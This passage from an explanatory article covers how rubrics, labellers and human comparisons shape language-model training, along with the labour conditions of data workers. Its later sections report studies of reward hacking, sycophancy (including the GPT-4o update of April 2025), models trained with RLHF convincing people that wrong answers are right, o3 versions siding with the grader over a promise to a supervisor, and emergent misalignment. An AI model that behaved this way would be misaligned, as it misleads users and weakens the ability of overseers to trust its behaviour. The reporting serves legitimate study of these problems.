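Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline. All their judges were also language models. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations. After training on rubric scores, the model's coverage of the required points rose by five points, while the appropriateness of its answers fell by 28, to less than half its original level. Judges from two model families, working without a rubric, preferred the model from before this training. The paper attributes the result to adding up points, which lets several small merits make up for a serious fault, as in Draft B.

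### What experts cannot put into words

Suppose the email to the landlord ends, "Thank you so much for the interest you have taken in our boiler." A grading model might well accept this as civil, even though the sarcasm could start a quarrel. The labeller could add a penalty for sarcasm, but the grading model would then have to recognise sarcasm, and the rubric can't give it that ability.

If the rules for writing a rubric require most readers to agree on whether an answer meets each criterion, experts will tend to write about formulas, deadlines and steps and neglect tone. Professionals in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting wrote the criteria in *ProfBench* (2025), and 62.9% of those criteria concern reasoning.

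Brendan Foody, the head of Mercor, which sells this work, says the real opportunity is to teach models "judgment, nuance, and taste" (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*). Mercor's contractors grade models' work against detailed rubrics, which can convey taste only as far as the contractors can describe it.

Experts who share a rubric also tend to disagree about the qualities hardest to define. Human graders in *FrontierFinance* gave almost identical scores overall, with a correlation of 0.986. When graders and the lead expert differed, they disagreed mostly about whether someone else could check, maintain and rely on the AI's financial models, and rarely about the numbers.

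A rubric may work better as a guide to an overall judgement than as a replacement for one. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the grading model read all the criteria and gave a single grade, and worse results when a program added up the points. This is consistent with *JudgmentBench*, where comparisons did better than rubric scoring.

### Penalties, tailored criteria and revision

The obvious remedy for padded answers is to penalise them. *HealthBench Professional* adjusts its scores for length, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results. In early trials for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist, and gave it the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly, without irrelevant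 material, and in a suitable tone. This requirement restores some of the overall judgement that the checklist had broken into parts.

There is less evidence that penalties for specific faults help. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the penalties from a set of model-written rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the penalties were too vague, because predicting a model's worst mistakes takes human expertise. HealthBench may also understate the benefit of penalties, since it gives most of its weight to what an answer includes.

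In medicine, a separate rubric for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria such as "the response is concise". Ye and Benton trained one model to write short stories and another to plan research, and found that separate rubrics barely improved the stories and did not improve the plans. A medical question has particular facts that its answer should include, but a story prompt gives a rubric writer little to list.

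Other methods are meant to make a rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores all answers to a prompt on the same random subset of that prompt's criteria and changes the subset during training, so that a model can't rely on a template that satisfies the full list.

Developers can also revise a rubric as the model changes. Ye and Benton did this several times during training, using new comments from their stand-in expert. The first revision helped the story-writing model, but later ones added little. The model's stories soon scored near the maximum under each new rubric without getting better in the expert's view. Fine-tuning the grader may have worked better because comments on particular stories contain judgements that are hard to turn into general criteria.

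## Who does the work and how it is paid and checked

AI developers usually buy rubrics and other human data from companies such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI. These companies recruit doctors, bankers and other professionals as independent contractors, give them tasks, and check and sell the results. Labelling can pay $180 an hour or less than a dollar an hour, and the terms people work under affect the quality of the data.

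### From photographs to professional work

Six years ago, much of the work required no special knowledge. In Venezuela, Rogelio, a former computer science teacher, and his 13-year-old son labelled cars and streets in photographs for two online platforms, Hive and Scale AI's Remotasks. Julián Posada, a professor at Yale, described their work in a November 2026 essay for Rest of World, which Infobae summarised. Rogelio earned just over $2 on his first day. On their best day, in December 2020, the family earned $20 for pointing out objects in people's homes. That task disappeared early in 2021, and their earnings then fell below Hive's minimum for payment, $5 a week.

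*Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 labellers, most of them in Venezuela. Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026) reports that some earned as little as 50 cents an hour and that most didn't know who they were working for. According to AFP, the researcher Antonio Casilli found that labellers are generally between 18 and 30, live mostly in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education.

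Once a model writes fluent answers, examples and feedback from people who know less about a subject do little to improve it, so developers now look for people who can judge its chemistry, legal reasoning or command of a less common language. Mercor began in 2023 by matching overseas engineers with technology companies, and moved into training data because AI developers kept asking it for experts. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA (2026). That was about double its October 2025 valuation. Bianet puts Mercor's annualised gross revenue at roughly $2 billion in June 2026, though this presumably includes money Mercor passes on to its contractors.

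The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 labellers for an article in The Verge and New York Magazine (March 2026). He reports that about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week, by the company's count, and that Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates. Recruiters have advertised for chefs, police sergeants and experts in the humour of North American teenagers. Nieman Lab found that some reporters with over a decade of experience were writing test prompts and grading answers for Scale AI's platform Outlier.

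Many of these people write "stumpers", prompts that a developer's model can't yet handle. On some Mercor projects, teams of consultants or lawyers role-play an invented company for days and produce a hundred or more emails, notes and forecasts. Other labellers then use these documents to build stumpers.

Mathematicians correct a model's reasoning as well as its answers. The writer circe describes in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* how a friend, R, did this for Outlier while at university. R wrote a question with a single final answer. The model had that answer and tried to write out the steps leading to it. R marked and corrected the first wrong line, and the model continued from there. A complete correct solution typically took up to three or four corrections.

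### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Hourly rates vary enormously, and many of the best-known figures are advertised maximums.

| Work | Hourly rate | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| US physicians, Outlier | $180 | Advertised maximum, November 2026 |
| Swahili work in Tanzania, Outlier | $12.50 | Advertised maximum, November 2026 |
| Tagalog work in the Philippines, Outlier | $7.50 | Advertised maximum, November 2026 |
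| Mathematics questions, Outlier | $50 | Advertised rate |
| Reviewing others' mathematics questions, Outlier | $25 | Rate paid |
| Copywriting, Mercor | $45 | Advertised minimum |
| Tagging Instagram videos, Mercor | $21, then $16 | Rates paid before and after November 2025 |

None of these rates is an average, and labellers may earn much less than the advertised rate. About half of R's tasks were reviews, so if he spent equal time on reviewing and writing, he averaged $37.50 an hour instead of $50. He also earned nothing when the model answered his question too easily. One unpaid hour for every three paid ones would have reduced his average to about $28. He had also done two hours of unpaid training.

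Mercor's rates depend heavily on the project. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter recalls reading in a Facebook group that the company paid writers $150 an hour. About 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour until Mercor ended the project in November 2025. Mercor then invited them to do the same work for $16 an hour on a project with a new name.

Outlier's highest rate in the table is 24 times its lowest. The rates are for different jobs, although Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, calls this different pay for the same work. The medical work includes inventing complex heart cases and assessing a model's reports on them. The jobs also differ in credentials, language and country all at once, so it's impossible to tell from the gap how much each one affects pay.

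Comparing pay within the same country gives a better idea of what credentials are worth. The top rate for US physicians is roughly ten times what Mercor paid its video taggers, many of them also in the United States, although this compares one company's maximum with another's actual pay. The effect of country is clearest when the task is the same. *Cognitive Sweatshops*, an opinion piece in E-International Relations, cites a global survey in which people doing identical tasks for the same clients received different pay depending on where they lived. It adds that recruiters offer Latin American labellers to US clients at about a third of US wages.

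Language limits who can compete for a job. Outlier's rates for Swahili and Tagalog are low, even though far fewer people can judge an answer in Swahili than in English. Local wages therefore seem to affect pay more than a shortage of workers does. Even a low rate can be attractive where inflation is high, because many platforms pay in dollars.

### Working for an unnamed client

Much of the insecurity comes from how developers order data. A developer whose model is weak at chemistry orders a batch of chemistry tasks, then pauses the work to see whether training on the batch helps. It may order more, change its requirements or go to another supplier. If the new tasks take longer than the supplier estimated, the supplier cuts pay or presses people to work faster.

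Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew while time limits got shorter and pay fell. Mercor paused the first project of a woman he calls Katya after she had worked on it for two days, and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed.

Victoria, a communications specialist whom Bianet interviewed, lost most of her work although nothing was cancelled. The client cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project tripled, and her paid work fell from twenty hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. She spent much of the remaining time refreshing the page, unpaid, in case a task appeared. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50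 in-depth interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, describes reduced pay for time over the limit.

Mercor has contractors install Insightful, a program that tracks their computer activity to the second, and can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. A television producer told Dzieza that when he exceeded a time limit, he switched Insightful off and finished the task unpaid because he was afraid of losing his place. His unpaid work also hid from Mercor how long its tasks took. Monitoring also creates a privacy risk. According to Bianet, labellers sued Mercor in April 2026 after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. Ciraolo's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) reports an accusation that Outlier tracks its labellers and passes their data to third parties without consent.

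Labellers usually know the developer only as "the client", and their contracts forbid them to name it even if they find out. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy keeps pay down because people can't prove their experience. Secrecy probably also makes the work harder, since a labeller who doesn't know what the model is for has less information for deciding what a good answer is.

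Higher pay doesn't give workers more control over these terms. Outlier can withhold payment during an investigation and close an account for any reason without notice, and Posada found the same wording in the 2021 terms of Remotasks. Hendrix (2026) describes this as the spread of gig-style terms even to doctors and lawyers in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*.

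Mercor's spokesperson replied to Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Scale AI closed Remotasks in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. It attributed the closure to stronger security rules and said it had given three weeks' notice, but later admitted that Kenyan labellers never received the notices. Scale AI's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) argues that discussions of AI and jobs overlook the people who teach the models, and cites an economic study the company commissioned.

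Some labellers do well. Longreads quotes Dzieza's account of a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, criticises low wages and unpaid waiting but also says that US labellers value flexible, accessible work. One woman Posada interviewed had a health condition that kept her at home during the pandemic, and labelling was her only income. These accounts come from people who agreed to talk, so they can't show what share of labellers are satisfied. But labellers at several companies complain that work ends suddenly and time limits shrink.

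### Contractors or employees

In the United States, independent contractors generally have no right to overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits. A company can therefore keep far more of them waiting for work than it needs. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that data companies control the work too closely for labellers to count as independent contractors.

In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, in San Francisco Superior Court, Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law. The court gave preliminary approval and set a final hearing for 30 October 2026, but the judge had not ruled by 17 November. About $4.2 million could go to lawyers' fees, leaving about $8.3 million before other costs. Even if the court gives final approval, the settlement would not establish whether the labellers were employees.

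*White v. Mercor*, in Texas, is at an earlier stage. The plaintiffs say that Mercor sets rates, controls hours, watches screens and deducts time before paying. Mercor asked the court to send the dispute to individual arbitration, where labellers would have to bring their claims one by one. The court ruled on that request and on a motion to dismiss on 12 November, but had not published the text of its decision by 16 November. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which are not parties to the case.

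The outcome could directly affect pay, because minimum-wage laws generally protect employees, not contractors. Mercor offered its video taggers $16 an hour, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Dzieza reports that people in those states kept working because they needed the money.

### How companies check the work

Companies begin checking workers when they recruit them. InstructGPT's contractors had to pass a test of how well their judgements matched the researchers'. Many data companies now add a video interview conducted by an AI system, which also measures speaking pace and counts filler words, according to Bianet. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. But an automated interview costs very little, so a low acceptance rate may reflect the number of applicants more than the quality of those accepted.

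A company can check labellers as they work by mixing in items whose answers it already knows. If it uses 20 yes-or-no items and requires 16 correct answers, someone who guesses will pass less than 1% of the time, but someone who is right 85% of the time will fail about 17% of the time. The company therefore needs more items before it can fairly dismiss anyone. Known answers work well for questions such as whether a post contains a listed slur. They work badly for the email to the landlord, which has many good versions, and for matters of opinion, where they penalise honest disagreement.

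Giving the same item to several people catches some mistakes. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. The extra labels don't help when all three make the same mistake, such as missing the sarcasm in a remark.

Long answers and rubrics need a reviewer because two experts will rarely write the same text, so their work can't be checked by seeing whether it matches. On Outlier, other mathematicians had to approve each of R's questions and answers. Reviewers can also correct a submission instead of just rejecting it, but review takes more of the experts' time, which is the main expense.

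### Estimating each labeller's reliability

A company can also estimate how reliable its labellers are using only their labels. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 first estimates each item's true label from the labels it received. It uses those estimates to work out how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake, then estimates the true labels again, giving more weight to the better labellers. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. The method needs several labels for each item.

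REALM, the method of Ghiasvand and colleagues, works even with one label per item because it estimates reliability while training the model. It gives each labeller *i* a reliability *a*ᵢ between 0 and 1. If there are *K* possible labels and the model gives label *y* a probability of *p*(*y*) for a particular text, the probability that labeller *i* chooses *y* is

$$P_i(y) = a_i \, p(y) + \frac{1 - a_i}{K}$$

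The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose labellers sort comments into toxic, neutral and healthy, and a labeller calls a comment toxic when the model gives that label a probability of 0.1. In ordinary fine-tuning, the upward push on the score for "toxic" would be 0.9. In REALM it is 0.66 if the labeller's reliability is 0.9 and 0.03 if it is 0.1, so the model learns almost nothing from the unreliable labeller.

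The same training step adjusts the estimate of the labeller's reliability. The estimate rises when the model gives the labeller's choice a probability above the chance rate, 1/*K*, and falls when the probability is lower. Here the probability is 0.1 and the chance rate is one in three, so the estimate falls slightly. Someone who labels at random will keep choosing labels to which the model gives a low probability, because random labels contain no pattern for the model to learn.

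Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not. They used only the labels from the most and least accurate workers and measured each model's accuracy against trusted labels.

| Training method | Accuracy with all labels | Accuracy with one label per comment |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 93.5% | 92.4% |
| Dawid and Skene's method, then fine-tuning | 91.6% | Not possible |
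| Majority vote, then fine-tuning | 84.9% | Not possible |
| Fine-tuning on every label equally | 84.6% | 84.7% |

REALM made almost no difference on GoEmotions, whose labellers were of similar quality. Its estimates of labeller reliability can also be poor when there are only two possible labels. In tests with simulated labellers who were right 90% of the time, it estimated this at 0.81 to 0.99 on questions with three or more options, but at 0.28 to 0.44 on questions with two. It still ranked the labellers correctly, but a company that dismissed everyone with an estimate below 0.5 would have dismissed even the best labellers.

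A more basic limitation is that REALM treats disagreement as error, so it may mark down the only labeller who recognises a coded insult. The method suits tasks that have an agreed standard.

### Deadlines and hidden chatbots

Time limits often tighten while the work gets harder. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 the models had improved so much that he was lucky to find one prompt a week that they failed on. A labeller who runs short of time may skip a fact-check, or choose the longer of two answers without reading either to the end, and the data used to train the reward model doesn't distinguish such a choice from a careful one.

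Deadlines also tempt people to use chatbots, which data companies strictly forbid. A retail expert writing stumpers for Mercor was at first allowed eight hours per task, then five, then three and a half. She turned off the monitoring program and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to word a request so that they couldn't answer it. She then had another chatbot make the prompt sound more human. Her case shows that workers under time pressure can get around monitoring, but it doesn't show how often they do.

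Undisclosed chatbot use can damage each kind of data differently. A stumper written with a chatbot may be based on the chatbot's prediction of its own weaknesses instead of a problem the expert has met at work. If a labeller asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, the reward model learns the chatbot's preference, including any bias toward longer answers, but the developer records that preference as a person's. Models trained on other models' output can also get gradually worse, which researchers call *model collapse*.

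Gunjal and colleagues' work with model-written medical rubrics showed that help from a model doesn't always make data worse. They could compare the results because they knew where each rubric came from, but a developer who doesn't know which rubrics came from a chatbot can't do this.

Covert chatbot use can also distort the statistical checks. Labellers who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with each other, which raises kappa even where the chatbot is wrong. REALM could rate these labellers as more reliable than a careful person working alone, because their answers follow a consistent pattern.

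### What papers leave out about labellers

Outsiders often can't judge how well researchers controlled these problems, because many papers say little about who did the labelling. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, which contained 2,667 labelling tasks. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details, after checking it against 41 papers coded by hand. It matched the coders' agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other.

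| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How researchers recruited the labellers | 90.4% |
| Labellers' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Whether the guidelines are available | 34.1% |
| Labellers' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Labellers' training | 18.7% |

Papers also often leave out pay and how researchers settled disagreements. When a paper omits a detail, readers can't tell whether the researchers attended to it. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the search favoured papers that mention human labelling in their title or abstract.

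Reporting on this work improved between 2018 and 2021, and continued to improve more slowly after a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. Papers that used people to evaluate a model gave less detail than papers that built a dataset, even though claims that one model is better than another often depend on the evaluators' judgement.

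## What models learn from human data besides the task

Even careful labellers can teach a model things they didn't intend to. Suppose labellers compare drafts of the tenant's email to the landlord and consistently prefer those that mention both earlier reports of the fault, which also tend to be longer. The comparisons record only which draft was preferred, so the reward model may give points for length as well as for mentioning the reports. Reinforcement learning then increases both length and mentions of the reports, and length is easier to add.

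*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an automatic grader's score as a sum, and the same description fits a reward model:

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here *r*_true is the answer's real quality, *B* is what the grader adds for features such as length or flattery, and ε is random error. Training increases the total, regardless of which term grows.

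### How score and quality come apart

*Over-optimisation* means training a model too hard against an imperfect score. At first the score and the quality of the answers both improve, but later the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Lambert points out that this differs from overfitting because the model isn't memorising its training data. It scores well on new prompts too, but the score no longer measures quality.

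Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen with human judges. They trained several summarising models against an early version of their reward model, letting each drift further from the starting model than the last. Labellers liked the summaries more after light training but less after heavy training. Eventually, labellers tended to like a summary less the higher the reward model scored it.

Tracing the whole curve this way would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and used the large one's scores as the measure of true quality.

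They did this with reinforcement learning and also with *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they took the average of the logarithm in the drift penalty, known as the KL divergence. Its square root is the distance *d*. The gain in true quality closely followed these formulas:

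$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant *a* reflects how fast quality improves at first, and *b* how fast the reward model's errors catch up. With invented values of 1 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*, best-of-n sampling would give these results:

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
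| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The small reward model's own score keeps rising down the table, so it doesn't show that quality peaked at 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error alone would not produce the fall in quality. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of score would still bring half a point of quality on average. For quality to fall, the reward model must make another kind of error, such as overrating unusual answers that its training comparisons didn't cover.

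Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better answers. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but collecting four times as many did. A stronger drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training at an earlier point on the curve. It didn't raise the peak, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

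More comparisons help less and less, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They derived a formula for the gain in true quality that *M* comparisons can support when the KL divergence may not exceed *K*:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on *M*, the number of comparisons, for values from 600 to 300,000, again with a large reward model in place of people, and the formula fitted well. If the gain is exactly proportional to √log *M*, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40%. The formula also implies that a developer with more data can allow more drift, but only in proportion to log *M*. The researchers selected among existing answers and did not train a model on the scores, so the numbers could differ in practice.

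A developer can watch for over-optimisation during training by using a second grader. In *Rubric Dropout*, researchers scored the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger one from another model family. If the two graders' scores move apart, the model is probably exploiting the training grader, because a grader that is always too generous by the same amount wouldn't make one score rise while the other falls. However, the second grader can be wrong too.

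### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear rather than what is accurate. If the tenant writes "I'm sure I can stop paying rent until the boiler works", a sycophantic model agrees, even where withholding rent could lead to eviction.

Human comparisons seem to encourage models to agree with users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested which features of an answer, such as truthfulness, predicted people's choices in a public set of comparisons. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors, even after accounting for truthfulness. The paper also found that assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, adjusted their feedback on a poem or argument to suit what the user said about it.

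Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a small bias in the comparisons can become a large one in the model. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.1 higher than correction. With a drift penalty of weight 0.05, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*², or about 7.4, which raises the rate of agreement to 65%. Training has much less effect on a model that is already sure of the facts. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time at the start, it would agree 7% of the time after training.

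To find out how common such biases are, the researchers took many factual questions and, for each one, generated 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

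Labellers might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, models trained on ratings from people who wrote the prompts themselves should be more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent labellers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

The bias toward validation in human comparisons may also be narrower than it first appeared. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of comparisons and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

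### Sycophancy before any comparisons

Comparisons cannot be the only cause, because models are sycophantic before they train on any. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The table averages their results over the three families:

| Sycophantic behaviour | Pretrained only | After demonstrations | After comparisons | Final model |
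|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validating people who ask for advice, or avoiding a challenge | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Training on comparisons raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase came in a final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, after which OLMo 3 sided with the user's opinion 94% of the time, up from 82% after training on comparisons.

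Yang and colleagues searched the training data for text that activated a direction associated with sycophancy inside each model. The highest-scoring datasets were all demonstrations, but the search doesn't show how the sycophancy got into them. Human approval may still have contributed, because developers often include answers from existing chat models among their demonstrations, and those models may have learned sycophancy from human comparisons of answers.

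People disagree about what causes sycophancy partly because they use the word for two behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every pretrained model shifted towards the claim, and shifted further when it came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Models could easily learn this from pretraining text, since professors usually are more reliable.

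In the other test, the user responded to each correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models mostly kept their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. Giving in to an objection that offers no reason therefore comes mainly from post-training, but not always from training on comparisons. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on demonstrations gave in most, and preference training reduced the problem.

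The pretrained models in Yang and colleagues' study abandoned correct answers far more often, possibly because the objections in that study grew stronger over four rounds and included reasons and citations. A model that responds to evidence should sometimes change its answer in such a conversation, though not when the evidence is false.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Two days after the release, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

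OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The people who press these buttons also wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

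OpenAI's tests before the release failed for a related reason. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead because of the users' response. Because the trial measured approval, as the new reward did, it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if trial users like the model.

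### Length and confidence

A preference for long answers can come from labellers, from the reward model or from both. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model had learned a stronger preference for length than people had. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

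But length explained only a small part of the gains from training. After the researchers adjusted for length, the share of the largest model's summaries that people preferred to the reference summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to around 65%.

Shortening a model's answers may not fix them if the score it was trained on also encourages other faults. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a medical model trained on rubric scores gave less appropriate answers than before and wrote four times as much. Told "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters. Cutting its answers by 42% didn't make them more appropriate. The researchers also edited the model's pre-training-run answers to 300 medical cases to see what changed the score. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model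 can therefore raise its score by adding loosely relevant details, even if it leaves out what the patient most needs to know.

Post-training also makes models more certain without a matching gain in accuracy. Yao and colleagues measured the difference between the log probabilities of a model's two most likely answers. Post-training made this difference about 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy changed by a few points on three of the four question sets and by up to 17 on the fourth. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 0.89 or more, well above their accuracy.

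A model's certainty can hide sycophancy. Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer, which shifts the model's preference toward it by 2 points. If the model favored the correct answer by 3 points, its answer stays the same, but if it favored it by only 1, its answer changes. A model that changes fewer answers may therefore be just as easily influenced, and its greater certainty also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

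Labellers may reward a confident tone, but this can't fully explain the larger leads, because in the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 families the leads grew during training on demonstrations, before any training on comparisons. An answer's tone can also differ from the model's underlying probabilities. InstructGPT, for example, learned to hedge even when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin.

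### Convincing answers

Labellers can't penalise mistakes they don't notice, so training can reward answers that hide mistakes well. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts, or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often without being correct more often, although the researchers had not set out to train a deceptive model. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. People with more time might have caught more of the mistakes,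 but labellers under tight deadlines work in similar conditions to these.

### Opinions and turns of phrase

Human feedback can also move a model towards the views of a particular group. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models with only pretraining gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people.

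The shift may have come from the labellers' own views, since many of InstructGPT's labellers were young graduates, but it could also have come from the guidelines or the choice of prompts. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train the same model on comparisons from different groups of labellers who follow the same guidelines.

Reinforcement learning can exaggerate labellers' preference for certain phrases, just as it exaggerates their preference for agreement. If many labellers come from one region and slightly favour a phrase common there, the model may use it much more often after training. Models can also learn phrasing more directly from demonstrations, as translation models do with the stiff wording of human translations.

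### Learning what the grader wants

A model can earn a high score by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader rewards. When both lead to the same behaviour, that behaviour doesn't show which the model is doing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed.

Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents describing a grader that rewards one style of code and users or OpenAI leaders who want the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes the code that it believes the grader rewards, the model is *reward-seeking*. The two preferences must conflict, because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. To check the method, the researchers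 applied it to models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on neutral choices such as single or double quotation marks. Behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the conflict did not involve the grader, so later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to new beliefs in general.

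Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing a task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed would score well. Its good behaviour in a test would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves when it expects a different grader or none. These were unreleased versions, and the tests involved coding, where models receive a lot of reinforcement learning. The grader in the invented documents was also automatic. A reward model trained on human comparisons gives a model the same incentive to do what scores well, but Højmark and colleagues didn't measure how strongly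 models respond to that incentive in ordinary conversation.

### When bad examples spread

Demonstrations can change a model's behaviour far outside their subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile replies about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

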